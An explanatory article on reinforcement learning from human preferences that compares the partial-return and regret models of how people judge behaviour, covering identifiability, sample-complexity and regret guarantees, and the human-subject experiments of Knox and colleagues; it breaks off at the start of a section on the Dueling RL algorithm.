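# Sample-efficient reinforcement learning from preferences: guarantees under partial return and under other preference models

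## The learning problem and two models of preference

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, acts repeatedly in an environment and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Someone has to write that reward as a formula, which is hard to do well for many tasks. In *Dueling RL*, Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) point out that a small change in the reward can lead to very different behaviour, and that designing rewards takes much effort in fields such as robotics. Preference-based reinforcement learning, the best-known form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), doesn't need such a formula. Instead, a person says which of two stretches of behaviour is better, and the learner infers the task from many such answers.

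Answers from people take time and money to collect, so it matters how many an algorithm needs. Since about 2019, theorists have published algorithms with proofs that a certain number of episodes or answers is enough. These proofs need a model of how a person chooses between two stretches of behaviour. In the usual model, the person tends to pick the stretch with the larger total reward. In a competing model, the person tends to pick the stretch whose decisions depart less from optimal behaviour. A proof for one model does not automatically hold for the other, and the two can predict different preferences even in a task with a single decision.

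### States, values and advantages

The standard setting is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a number H of steps per episode, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each step the learner sees the state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probabilities that depend only on s, a and the step number, and the move has a reward r. (Counting the step number as part of the state keeps it out of the notation.) A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode, and a segment is any contiguous part of one. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. In the textbook version the learner knows the reward function, whereas in learning from preferences the function exists but is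 hidden from the learner.

A policy π is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. Its value V^π(s) is the reward it collects on average from state s to the end of the episode. Q^π(s,a) is the same average when the learner takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. V* and Q* are these two functions for an optimal policy, and anyone who knows the environment can compute them backwards from the last step, after which V* is zero:

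Q*(s,a) = average over s′ of [ r + V*(s′) ]

V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) among the actions a

The optimal advantage is the difference A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s). It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. An optimal advantage of −3 means the action reduces expected reward by three units, even if every later action is optimal.

The word "regret" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse because some papers need both. Learner's regret is the total value an algorithm loses over all its episodes, compared with always playing the best policy. Segment regret is the negated sum of the optimal advantages along one stretch of behaviour, whoever produced it. Learner's regret accumulates over thousands of episodes, while a person can in principle judge segment regret from a single clip. The expected segment regret of a full trajectory produced by a policy equals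 the value that policy loses, but a bound on learner's regret is still a different kind of statement from an assumption about segment regret.

### Learning from comparisons

In the protocol of Pacchiano and colleagues the learner chooses two policies per round and runs each for one episode. A person compares the two trajectories and returns a single bit. The preference model behind this has two parts. A score is a number attached to each trajectory, and a link function turns the difference of two scores into a probability:

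P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ( score(τ₁) − score(τ₂) ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This σ is the logistic function, which makes the formula the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. If two options have equal scores, each is preferred with probability 0.5. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option is preferred with probability about 0.73, and if they differ by 5, with probability 0.993. The probability depends only on the difference between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing that the learner could observe. Doubling all scores, however, describes a person who picks the higher-scoring option more often.

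The learner estimates scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the score function that makes the answers it received most probable. In practice it minimises the sum of −log σ(score of winner − score of loser) over all comparisons. Suppose people have compared one pair of trajectories a hundred times. If the first won 62 times, the best-fitting score difference is log(62/38), about 0.49. If it won all hundred, there is no best fit, because a larger difference always fits a little better. Pacchiano and colleagues avoid this problem by penalising large parameters and capping their size, with a cap the learner has to know beforehand.

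### Partial return and segment regret

Nothing so far depends on what the score is made of. Write R(ξ) for the partial return of a segment ξ, the sum of rewards collected within it, and D(ξ) for its segment regret, the negated sum of A*(s,a) along it. The partial-return model is then

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ( R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) )

and the regret model is

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ( D(ξ₂) − D(ξ₁) )

The order flips because lower segment regret is better. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing the partial return model with the regret model, which better predicted the human preferences they collected. Both models are now in common use, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats them as the two mainstream choices.

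*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) makes explicit that the two formulas have the same form. In both, the score is a sum over steps of a function g, where g is the reward r under partial return and the optimal advantage A* under regret. A learner can fit g by maximum likelihood with the same code in either case, but the result is an estimate of r in the first case and of A* in the second, and the data include no label showing which.

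A grid-world example in both papers by Knox and colleagues shows how the two models differ. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The example compares a segment of two optimal steps with a segment of two suboptimal ones. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will split evenly between them. Their regrets, however, are 0 and 4, because each step in the wrong direction adds 1 for the step itself and 1 for the step needed to undo it. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the optimal segment with probability σ(4), about 0.98. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer it too.

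Partial return misses here that one segment ends nearer the goal and the other farther away. When transitions are deterministic, segment regret takes exactly this into account. Each Q*(s,a) is then simply r + V*(s′), the values of the intermediate states cancel along the segment, and

D(ξ) = V*(first state) − [ R(ξ) + V*(last state) ]

So segment regret is partial return corrected for where the segment began and where it stopped. Knox and colleagues give another example, with two cars near a brick wall. One is driving fast towards the wall but has not hit it yet. The other has just avoided a crash, with only a scrape. The car about to crash has both the higher segment regret and the higher partial return. Its partial return is higher because the crash happens after the segment ends.

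The same formula shows when the choice of model makes no difference. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, that both segments begin in the same state and that both end in terminal states, where V* is zero. Then V*(first state) is the same for both segments and cancels, so D(ξ₂) − D(ξ₁) equals R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) and the two models give identical probabilities. Knox and colleagues note this special case. It may apply to language models. When a language model writes an answer, one can treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state, as *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) does. Appending a token is deterministic, so two complete answers to one prompt seem to meet all three conditions, provided that the episode ends with the answer and no user or tool replies in between. The claim about complete answers is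 an inference from the formula, not a result in either paper.

### The lottery task

In a stochastic environment, the two models can differ even for full trajectories from a common start. Knox and colleagues show this with a one-decision task. The safe action gives a reward of 0, and the risky action gives +11 or −10 with equal probability. No further reward follows. Then Q*(start, safe) = 0 and Q*(start, risky) = 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. The risky action is therefore slightly better, with V*(start) = 0.5, A*(start, risky) = 0 and A*(start, safe) = −0.5.

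The three possible trajectories are safe, won and lost. The paper uses the task to study a person who never errs. The probabilities below come from putting the task's rewards into the two logistic formulas.

| Comparison | Partial-return model | Regret model |
|---|---|---|
| won preferred to safe | σ(11) ≈ 0.99998 | σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 |
| safe preferred to lost | σ(10) ≈ 0.99995 | σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38 |
| won preferred to lost | σ(21) ≈ 1 | σ(0) = 0.5 |

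Under partial return, the person judges the outcome, so they almost surely prefer "risky" to "safe" if the risk ends in a win and almost surely do not if it ends in a loss. Under the regret model, they prefer "risky" with probability 0.62 whatever the outcome. A win and a loss count as equally good because the same correct decision led to both.

The deterministic formula for segment regret would give the lost gamble a regret of 0.5 − (−10) = 10.5 and the won gamble −10.5, so an optimal decision could look worse than the safe one. Knox and colleagues therefore add to the formula, at each transition, the amount by which the result exceeded its expected value, [r + V*(s′)] − Q*(s,a). This amount is −10.5 after a loss and +10.5 after a win, which makes the gamble's segment regret zero either way. The sum of these amounts along a trajectory is its luck term, the part of the return that comes from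 chance transitions and not from decisions, and it has mean zero under every policy.

If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average and the safe action becomes optimal. Knox and colleagues observe that a person who judges by partial return and never errs still prefers a win to "safe" and "safe" to a loss, so no number of these answers can reveal which action is better. With the logistic link, the answers do carry that information, but only in rare reversals. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that a person prefers "safe" to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons when the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is 9. After 8,000 comparisons, the learner would expect roughly one reversal with the smaller prize and would most likely see none with the larger, which is too small a difference to identify the better action reliably. Under the regret model, the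 same change of prize lowers the probability that "risky" beats "safe" from 0.62 to 0.38. Taking the majority of a hundred comparisons would then identify the right action about 99 times in 100.

A comparison is informative when the link function σ is steep at the score difference between the two trajectories. Pacchiano and colleagues capture this in a constant κ (kappa), the largest value of one over the slope of σ across the scores that the learner's prior bounds allow. κ is at least 4, its value for evenly matched trajectories. It is 4.3 if the bounds allow differences of up to 0.5, about 60,000 for differences of up to 11, and more than a billion if they allow the 21 points between a win and a loss. Because κ depends on the prior bounds and not on the true scores, a learner benefits from small score differences only if its prior bounds already limit them to small values.

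### What a guarantee states

Published guarantees bound either the learner's regret or its sample complexity. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is within a tolerance ε of the best. Kausik and colleagues define an algorithm's sample complexity as the smallest number of episodes after which the policy it outputs is ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen failure probability. The tolerance has to suit the task. In the lottery, always playing safe loses exactly 0.5, so a learner could satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.5 without learning anything.

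A regret bound charges the learner for its performance while it is still learning. When it plays two policies per round, Pacchiano and colleagues charge it for the average of the two:

learner's regret = sum over T rounds of [ V* − ½ (value of first policy + value of second policy) ]

(They write expected scores where this formula has values.) Regret counts both policies so that an algorithm can't keep it low by pairing a good policy with a bad one. Kausik and colleagues prove that if a standard algorithm treats winning the comparison as its reward, it drifts towards playing the best policy against the worst one. It then wins its comparisons, but its regret by this measure grows in proportion to T.

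Typical bounds grow like the square root of T. Suppose the learner's regret after T rounds is at most C√T, where C collects the size of the problem and the difficulty of the comparisons. Dividing by T gives an average loss per round of at most C/√T. This average is also the expected loss of a simple procedure: before each new episode, draw one of the policies already played at random and follow it. The loss falls below ε once

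C/√T ≤ ε, that is, once T ≥ (C/ε)²

With C = 20 and ε = 0.1 this takes 40,000 rounds, and halving ε takes four times as many.

The calculation covers the mixture, which draws a new policy for every episode. A guarantee for a single policy that is drawn once and kept must also account for the chance of a bad draw. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) shows that the loss is at most three times the average with probability at least 2/3. Chen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to state the general version, in which the loss is at most the average divided by δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this multiplies the number of rounds by 400. Kausik and colleagues state a conversion that depends only logarithmically on δ, apparently for a single draw. But their proof uses the average loss of all the policies in place of the loss of the one drawn, so it supports the guarantee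 only for the mixture.

Converting a sample-complexity bound into a regret bound loses more than the reverse conversion. An algorithm with a sample-complexity bound can learn first and then play its output for the remaining episodes, but it may incur large regret while learning. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* gives an example in which a sample complexity proportional to 1/ε⁴ becomes regret proportional to T^(4/5), well above √T.

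Episodes and human judgements need to be counted separately. A robot may run a million simulated episodes overnight, but no one will label a million comparisons. Query complexity is the number of judgements needed for a near-optimal policy, and *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) treats it as a separate quantity alongside the learner's regret and computing time. Its algorithms request a judgement only when the outcome of the comparison is uncertain. The interface in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If these roughly agree on a new trajectory, the interface supplies the reward itself. Otherwise, a person compares the trajectory with a fixed reference. With this interface, the number of judgements does not grow with the number of episodes that the underlying algorithm needs.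 A bound on episodes alone can therefore greatly overstate the number of judgements needed, or leave it undetermined.

The meaning of such a bound depends on how people score trajectories, because Pacchiano and colleagues measure the learner's regret in units of score. If people score full trajectories by their return, a policy's expected score is its value, so the theorem bounds lost reward. If they score them by negated segment regret, the theorem, where its other assumptions hold, bounds a loss in summed optimal advantages. That loss translates into lost reward only because segment regret equals lost value in expectation.

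## Deciding which model the preferences follow

A preference model can be unsuitable for learning in two ways. People may not follow it, or they may follow it but the learner still can't tell which policy is best, however many answers they give. The second problem is a mathematical property of the model.

### What unlimited preferences would settle

Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if a learner with unlimited preferences from that model is certain to find the right optimal policies. Their definition supposes a dataset in which every pair of n-step segments appears infinitely often, each time with a label drawn from the model. The learner is given the environment's dynamics but not the reward function or the discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. It chooses a reward function and a discount factor that make the labels as probable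 as possible. The model is identifiable if, for every task and every n, any such choice has exactly the same set of optimal policies as the true reward function and discount factor, even if the chosen reward function differs from the true one.

The regret model meets this definition. The proof assumes only that a segment with lower segment regret is preferred to one with higher regret more than half the time, and that two segments with equal regret are each preferred half the time. It therefore covers both the logistic model and a person who never errs. Because every pair appears infinitely often and the learner may choose any reward function, a best-fitting one reproduces every preference probability and must rank all segments in the same order as the true reward function. Regret is never negative and is zero only when every action in the segment is optimal, so the top-ranked segments are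 exactly the optimal ones. An action is optimal in a state if and only if a top-ranked segment contains it there. Two reward functions that produce the same ranking therefore have the same optimal actions in every state and the same optimal policies.

Under partial return, the highest-ranked segments are those that collect the most reward within n steps, but they may contain bad decisions, as when the car speeds towards the wall. Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which the partial-return model is not identifiable.

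### Where partial return leaves the best policy open

In the lottery task, error-free answers based on partial return are the same whether the prize is 11 or 9. In utility theory terms, such answers give only the order of the outcomes, while a choice between gambles also depends on the sizes of the gaps between them. A person who judges by segment regret and never errs prefers both a win and a loss to "safe" if the prize is above 10, and prefers "safe" to both if it is below 10. The deterministic formula for segment regret has the same weakness as partial return here, because it includes the effect of luck on the outcome.

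The problem can also arise in deterministic tasks, and Knox and colleagues construct one that shows this. For example, suppose an agent can either end the episode at once with a reward of −10 or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if the reward for each of its steps is −4, for a total of −8, but worse if it is −6, for a total of −12. People who compare single steps prefer a detour step to the −10 step in both cases, so without noise their answers are identical.

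Under partial return, even noisy preferences between segments of equal length may not identify the best policy when episodes can differ in length. Adding a constant c to every reward adds cn to the return of every n-step segment, so the difference between two such segments doesn't change, and neither do the preference probabilities. But it adds cm to the return of an m-step episode, so a positive c favours longer episodes. In the grid world that gives a reward of −1 per step, adding 2 makes each of those rewards +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because a shift that changes which actions are optimal also changes the optimal advantages, and therefore the preferences.

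Researchers who assume partial return have dealt with the shift by normalising or regularising the learned reward, or by making all episodes equally long. Knox and colleagues object that these choices affect which policies are optimal, and that researchers usually don't discuss this. They instead set the reward after an episode ends to zero and include segments that end early. A three-step segment that reaches the goal after one step then has one real reward and two zeros, so comparing it with a longer drive gives information about the penalty for an extra step. They call this remedy imperfect because people may not assign zero value to the time after an episode ends.

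The remaining case is an unknown discount factor with one-step segments. Suppose a quick action gives a reward of 1 now, and a patient action gives 0 now and 3 one step later. The patient action is worth 2.7 with γ = 0.9, which is more than the quick action, but only 0.6 with γ = 0.2, which is less. Under partial return, comparisons of single steps can establish all the rewards but never γ, because γ only affects rewards after the first step. Under the regret model, γ enters even a one-step segment through the value of what follows. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known work on fine-tuning language models from preferences uses one-step segments. If a whole answer counts as one step and nothing follows it, γ makes no difference, but it starts to matter in a conversation with several turns.

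### Why the finite-sample guarantees still stand

The published guarantees for partial return are consistent with these results because their assumptions exclude all three cases. Every episode has the same number of steps, H, so adding c to every reward adds cH to every return and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. There is no unknown discount factor. The learner also knows the form of the noise, so it can infer the sizes of score differences. If one trajectory beats another in a fraction p of infinitely many comparisons, their score difference under the logistic model is log(p/(1−p)). A short derivation (not a published theorem) shows that the learner can then work out every trajectory's return up to a common constant, average the returns over the trajectories that each policy produces, and rank the policies. If it knows the shape of the link function but not its scale, the recovered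 returns are also multiplied by an unknown positive factor, which doesn't change the ranking.

The guarantees depend on this noise through κ. As answers approach certainty, κ grows without limit, so a bound that increases with κ gradually weakens toward the failure that occurs without noise.

A task in which episodes end early can still satisfy the fixed-horizon assumption if the learner pads every episode to H steps with a terminal state. Adding a constant to every reward, including those of the padding, then leaves score differences unchanged, but adding it only to the real steps changes the difference between a short episode and a long one and so affects the answers. This applies to comparisons of full padded trajectories. A dataset of short clips cut from the middle of episodes can still have the problem.

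The assumption about the form of the noise is harder to satisfy. Suppose that people judge the lottery by partial return but err in 10% of comparisons, however large the difference. A win then beats "safe", "safe" beats a loss, and a win beats a loss, each in 90% of comparisons. A learner that fits the logistic model to equal numbers of each comparison puts "safe" exactly midway between a win and a loss, by symmetry. It therefore assigns "risky" and "safe" the same value, whether the prize is 9, 11 or 1,000. (This calculation is not in the literature discussed so far.) A learner with the wrong link function can thus get the values wrong even with unlimited data and the correct score.

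### Ambiguity as a comparison of invariances

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) offers a second way to look at the same limits. Several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data, so the paper compares sources of data by their invariances, the changes to the reward function that don't affect the data. A source is good enough for a given use of the learned reward, such as finding an optimal policy, if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same. For example, adding a constant to every reward never affects comparisons of equally long segments by partial return. The added constant is harmless when finding an optimal policy if all episodes have the same length, but it can be disastrous if their lengths vary.

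The regret model also has invariances, and one of them limits its identifiability result. If the optimal advantage A* of the true reward is used as a new reward function, an optimal policy collects 0 from every state, so the new V* is zero everywhere and the new optimal advantage is again A*. A person who judges by segment regret would give the same answers under both reward functions, so the learner cannot tell them apart. This doesn't matter while the environment stays the same, because both have the same optimal policies. But if a closed road later opens, the true reward may make it the best route while A* still penalises the turn into it. The theorem for the regret model therefore applies only to the environment in which people judged the segments.

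For partial return in random environments, Skalse and colleagues change the question people answer. Knox and colleagues report that each comparison is then between distributions over trajectories, so a person can compare "take the gamble" with "play safe" before anyone knows how the gamble ends. Skalse and colleagues also take the discount factor as given. Both groups study error-free answers for a similar reason: a result that needs noise depends on the noise's exact structure, as the 10% example shows.

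### How people judged in the delivery task

A model can be identifiable and still describe people poorly. To compare the two models on human answers, Knox and colleagues recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The subjects learned to steer a delivery van on a grid of 10 by 10 cells, practising on several maps. Reaching the destination gave +50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and both ended the episode. Any other move gave −1, or −2 on brick, with a further +1 for a coin and −1 for a roadblock. The instructions gave these rewards in dollars. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short drives, most of them three steps long, and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

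Of 143 subjects, the researchers removed 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 subjects gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs, not counting "can't tell" answers.

The van always moves as directed, so the difference in segment regret splits into two parts. Write ΔV(ξ) for the value V* of a segment's last state minus that of its first state. Then

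D(ξ₂) − D(ξ₁) = [ R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂) ] + [ ΔV(ξ₁) − ΔV(ξ₂) ]

The partial-return model contains only the first bracket. If it were right, ΔV would not affect people's answers among pairs with the same difference in partial return. Knox and colleagues tested this on the two groups of pairs with enough data, those whose partial returns differed by −1 and those whose partial returns differed by −2. The answers correlated with ΔV in both groups (rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), so people did take into account where a drive started and where it left the van.

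The researchers then measured how well each model predicted the answers, using cross-entropy loss, the average of −log of the probability that a model gave to the answer a person chose. They gave each model one free parameter, a factor that scales all rewards. They fitted this factor on nine tenths of the data and computed the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth (tenfold cross-validation).

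| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 0.5) | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicts better than the partial return model, but neither predicts well. The losses correspond to a geometric mean probability for the observed answer of about 0.54 under partial return and 0.56 under regret, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Answers of "same" account for some of the poor fit, since no model's loss on such an answer can be below 0.69. Over 1,812 answers, the small advantage adds up to a likelihood ratio of about e⁸⁵ in favour of regret. This ratio overstates the certainty because it treats the answers as independent, although each person gave about 36 of them.

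Knox and colleagues fitted separate weights for the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. The regret model requires weights of −1, 1 and 1, and the partial-return model requires 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. This indicates that the regret model overweights the value of the first state, to which people gave about half the weight the model requires. The misfit disappears when both segments start in the same state, because the value of that state cancels. This supports applying the regret model to algorithms that compare full episodes from a common start.

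The study's design limits how far these numbers generalise. It used a single task with no random transitions, so the data cannot show whether people excuse bad luck, which is where the two models differ most for full episodes. The researchers taught the subjects the reward function, whereas a person who labels a robot's behaviour normally applies standards that no one has written down. The researchers also chose many pairs on which the models disagree. These pairs help to tell the models apart, but a dataset of ordinary pairs would probably show a smaller difference in loss.

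The regret model predicted preferences better even though the task put it at a disadvantage. The model assumes that people can recognise both bad and optimal driving, but the task made bad driving easy to recognise and optimal driving hard to recognise.

### What the choice of model does to learning

Knox and colleagues also compared the learned policies, since predicting preferences is only a step towards a good policy. They generated 100 random deterministic variants of the delivery task. In each variant, they used each model to label the same pairs of three-step segments, then fitted a reward function to each set of labels, assuming the model that had produced it. They computed an optimal policy for each fitted reward and called it near-optimal if its true return exceeded 0.9 on a scale where random action scores 0 and optimal action scores 1. Their counts give the following numbers of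 near-optimal policies out of 100.

| Preferences per task | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret learner was ahead at every size, with and without noise in the labels. By these counts, it did better with 30 preferences than the partial-return learner did with 100. This is the closest the study comes to comparing query complexity, but it is an average over one family of small grids, not a bound. The advantage depends on short segments. With 20-step segments and error-free labels, the two learners performed about equally well. A likely reason is that judging a short segment by its regret gives information about what comes after it, and less of the episode remains after a long segment. Regret-based preferences would therefore improve the guarantees for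 full episodes less than these counts suggest.

In the same experiments, each learner did best on labels generated by the preference model it assumed. Assuming partial return when the labels followed regret hurt performance less than assuming regret when the labels followed partial return. Identifiability alone is therefore not a sufficient reason to adopt the regret model when it is unclear which model applies.

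The difference was starker with random transitions. Knox and colleagues built small grids in which certain cells gave a high or a low reward with equal probability, and trained each learner on 3,000 preferences per task. The regret learner found a near-optimal policy in all ten grids under each of four reward settings. When a win gave a reward of 1,000 and a loss gave −50, the partial-return learner failed in all ten, with or without noise. Here, as in the lottery, the score differences are so large that logistic noise almost never reverses an answer, so noise does not help the partial-return learner in practice, although in theory it should.

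The two models performed more similarly on the human preferences. The researchers split the 1,812 answers into equal parts and learned from each part separately. The regret model led to near-optimal policies more often when each part had about 18 to 91 answers, and both models always did when each had about 181 or more. On 100 other maps with the same rewards, the regret model did better at some part sizes and about equally well at others. The learned rewards could transfer to these maps despite the ambiguity between r and A* because the learner had to express the reward as a weighted sum of six map features, which severely restricts the possible rewards.

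This near-tie depended on extra data. Knox and colleagues first collected preferences between pairs of segments that always had the same number of steps before any ending, so those preferences could not determine the per-step penalty under partial return. The partial-return learner trained on these 1,437 preferences produced a policy that scored −12.7, far worse than random action, while the regret learner scored 0.999. The researchers then collected a second set solely to help the partial-return model, including segments that end early. Removing only the early-ending segments returned the partial-return score to −12.7. The comparison on the full data is therefore favorable to partial return. But the low score without the extra data comes from the varying length of episodes, so it does not count against a guarantee that fixes the horizon and compares full episodes.

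The regret model also requires extra computation, because its learner needs new V* and Q* functions whenever the reward estimate changes. Knox and colleagues approximated these from a stored collection of policies. Learning was still slower than under partial return, and the loss fluctuated so much that they kept the best estimate from the whole run instead of the last one.

### Whether people can learn to follow a model

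*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried to change how people judge, which the delivery experiment only measured. The researchers randomly assigned subjects to a control group, a group steered towards partial return or a group steered towards regret. One experiment displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it. Another taught subjects to calculate one of these quantities and judge by it, and a variant moved the trained subjects to a new task, with a spaceship and different rewards. The last changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

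The table gives the percentage of answers that agree with an error-free version of each model, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | Partial return: control, steered | Regret: control, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6, 75.3 | 55.9, 75.8 |
| Training, same task | 53.7, 75.5 | 68.8, 75.4 |
| Training, new task | 60.0, 86.3 | 72.9, 72.6 |
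| Changing the question | 54.8, 65.2 | 69.9, 68.7 |

The control groups are the most important evidence of which model people follow on their own, and the regret model agrees with more answers in all four. However, the control group of the display experiment is weak evidence. It had 50 participants across two stages and followed the procedure of the 2022 study, so it may consist largely of the same data. While practising, its subjects also saw the segment regret of their own drives, labelled "opportunity cost". If the subjects of the 2022 study saw this too, that study was biased towards regret.

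The other three control groups largely remove this worry. According to the paper's description of the interface, their practice drives displayed only the "score so far", which is partial return. Their answers still agreed with regret more often than with partial return, by 13 to 15 percentage points. However, these groups had only 29 people in total, and the screening was strict. In the question experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded 11 of the 20 people in the control group. The pattern may not hold for people who understand a task less well.

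A project that wants to use a guarantee for partial return could try training its labellers to follow that model, since training raised agreement with it considerably, even in a new task. But after training in the original task, about a quarter of the answers still disagreed with the model, and learning with it gave poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the poor policies to the model's identifiability problems, which training labellers cannot fix. Subjects trained on partial return also reported agreeing with the rule they had learned less often than those trained on regret did, with average ratings of 4.2 and 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

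Steering people towards regret was harder. Training worked in the original task but had no measurable effect in the new one, where subjects reported more difficulty concentrating and working out the regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect either. Untrained people already lean towards regret, which left less room for improvement.

In one experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made transitions random by adding tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could end badly. Asking about decision-making produced no significant shift, as before. They designed the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count outcomes and luck, but it moved answers significantly towards regret. Because each group had ten subjects and the effect was the opposite of the intended one, this experiment is weak evidence on whether people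 excuse bad luck, and the lottery question remains largely open for human judges.

### Testing a new set of preferences

Since wording and training can shift the answers, a practitioner has reason to test the preferences at hand instead of relying on either study. The test needs a task with a known reward function, because answers that follow the regret model for a reward r also follow the partial-return model for the reward A*. A partial-return learner free to fit any reward can therefore fit such answers equally well, so a good fit is not evidence for the partial-return model. The tester should build a small task that resembles the real one, teach people its rewards, compute V* and Q*, and collect answers with the same wording, instructions and screening as in the real project.

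How well the test distinguishes the partial-return model from the regret model depends on which pairs of segments it uses. Complete episodes from one start in a deterministic task can't distinguish them, because both models give identical probabilities. The clearest evidence comes from pairs for which one model predicts an even split. If two segments have equal partial return but different segment regret, the partial-return model predicts an even split, whatever the scale of the rewards. If that prediction is right, 100 independent answers would split 61 to 39 or more unevenly only about 3.5% of the time. If the real task has random transitions, the tester should also include pairs in which the same decision led to a good and a bad outcome. The two segments then have equal regret but different partial returns, so the regret model predicts an even split. Pairs for which the models predict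 opposite winners also help, and a sample of ordinary pairs from the project shows how often the difference matters in practice.

Next, the tester fits both models with a free temperature, a positive number β that multiplies the score difference:

P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = σ( β × [ score(ξ₁) − score(ξ₂) ] )

Each model needs its own β, chosen by maximum likelihood. Rewards have no natural unit, and differences in segment regret can be much larger or smaller than differences in partial return. With β fixed at 1, a model could lose the comparison merely because its scores were on the wrong scale.

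The comparison should use answers that were not used to fit the models. Holding out whole people is safer than holding out single answers, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. All answers to the same pair should also stay on the same side of the split. The tester computes the difference in held-out loss between the models for each person, then resamples people to see how much the average varies. Accuracy is worth reporting too, because it can disagree with loss. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that, in the spaceship task, untrained people conformed to regret more closely than trained people conformed to partial return, but accuracy gives the opposite order, with 73% for regret and 86% for partial return.

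Even if one preference model clearly predicts better than the others, a loss close to 0.69 means that it does little better than a coin flip, and a guarantee that assumes its probabilities are exact remains doubtful. If no model is clearly better and the task is deterministic, the practitioner can avoid the choice by asking people to compare only complete episodes that start from the same state.

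## Learning from trajectory comparisons: the algorithm of Pacchiano, Saha and Lee

In each round, LPbRL, the algorithm in *Dueling RL*, runs two policies for one episode each and gets one judgement comparing the two trajectories. T rounds therefore take 2T episodes and T judgements, so a bound on the number of rounds also bounds query complexity. Pacchiano and colleagues analyse two versions, one for a learner that knows the transition probabilities and one for a learner that has to estimate them.

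### A score built from known features

The learner describes each trajectory τ by a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(τ), which it knows how to compute. It doesn't know the weights w*, a second list of d numbers that measures how much each feature matters to the person. The score is the weighted sum

score(τ) = ⟨φ(τ), w*⟩ = φ₁(τ)·w*₁ + … + φ_d(τ)·w*_d

and the logistic link turns score differences into preference probabilities as before. For a robot that serves coffee, the features might be the number of cups delivered, the time taken and whether anything spilled.

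Partial return fits this form. If φ counts how often the trajectory takes each action in each state, and w* lists the rewards, the score is exactly the return. But neither the theorem nor its proof assumes that φ is a sum over steps. For example, φ can include whether anything spilled, which isn't a sum over steps because a second spill doesn't change it. In the first version of the paper, the score is introduced as the "total cumulative reward", but in the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2023 it is only a real-valued function. The guarantee covers any preferences whose score is linear in features that the learner can compute beforehand, which includes negated segment regret if such features exist for it.

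Because of this generality, the best action can depend on what happened earlier in the episode. For example, once the robot has spilled something, it has no further reason to drive slowly. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best history-dependent policy, which may use everything seen so far and not only the current state.

The learner also needs to know in advance a bound W on the length of w* and a bound B on the length of every φ(τ). A longer w* describes a more consistent person, so the model needs no separate temperature, but W must be large enough to cover someone who rarely errs.

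A policy's feature vector φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and its expected score is ⟨φ(π), w*⟩. Theorem 1 bounds the learner's regret in these expected scores. Pacchiano and colleagues also define regret in preference probabilities, and show that the two versions agree up to constant factors when W and B are at most 1. They define the probability that one policy beats another as σ applied to the difference in their expected scores. This is not the same as the fraction of comparisons that the first policy's trajectories would win. In the lottery task with a prize of 11, judged by partial return, "risky" beats "safe" with probability σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 under this definition, but its trajectories would win almost exactly half of the comparisons. The algorithm avoids this problem because it fits its model to people's answers about the trajectories they saw.

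### One round of the algorithm

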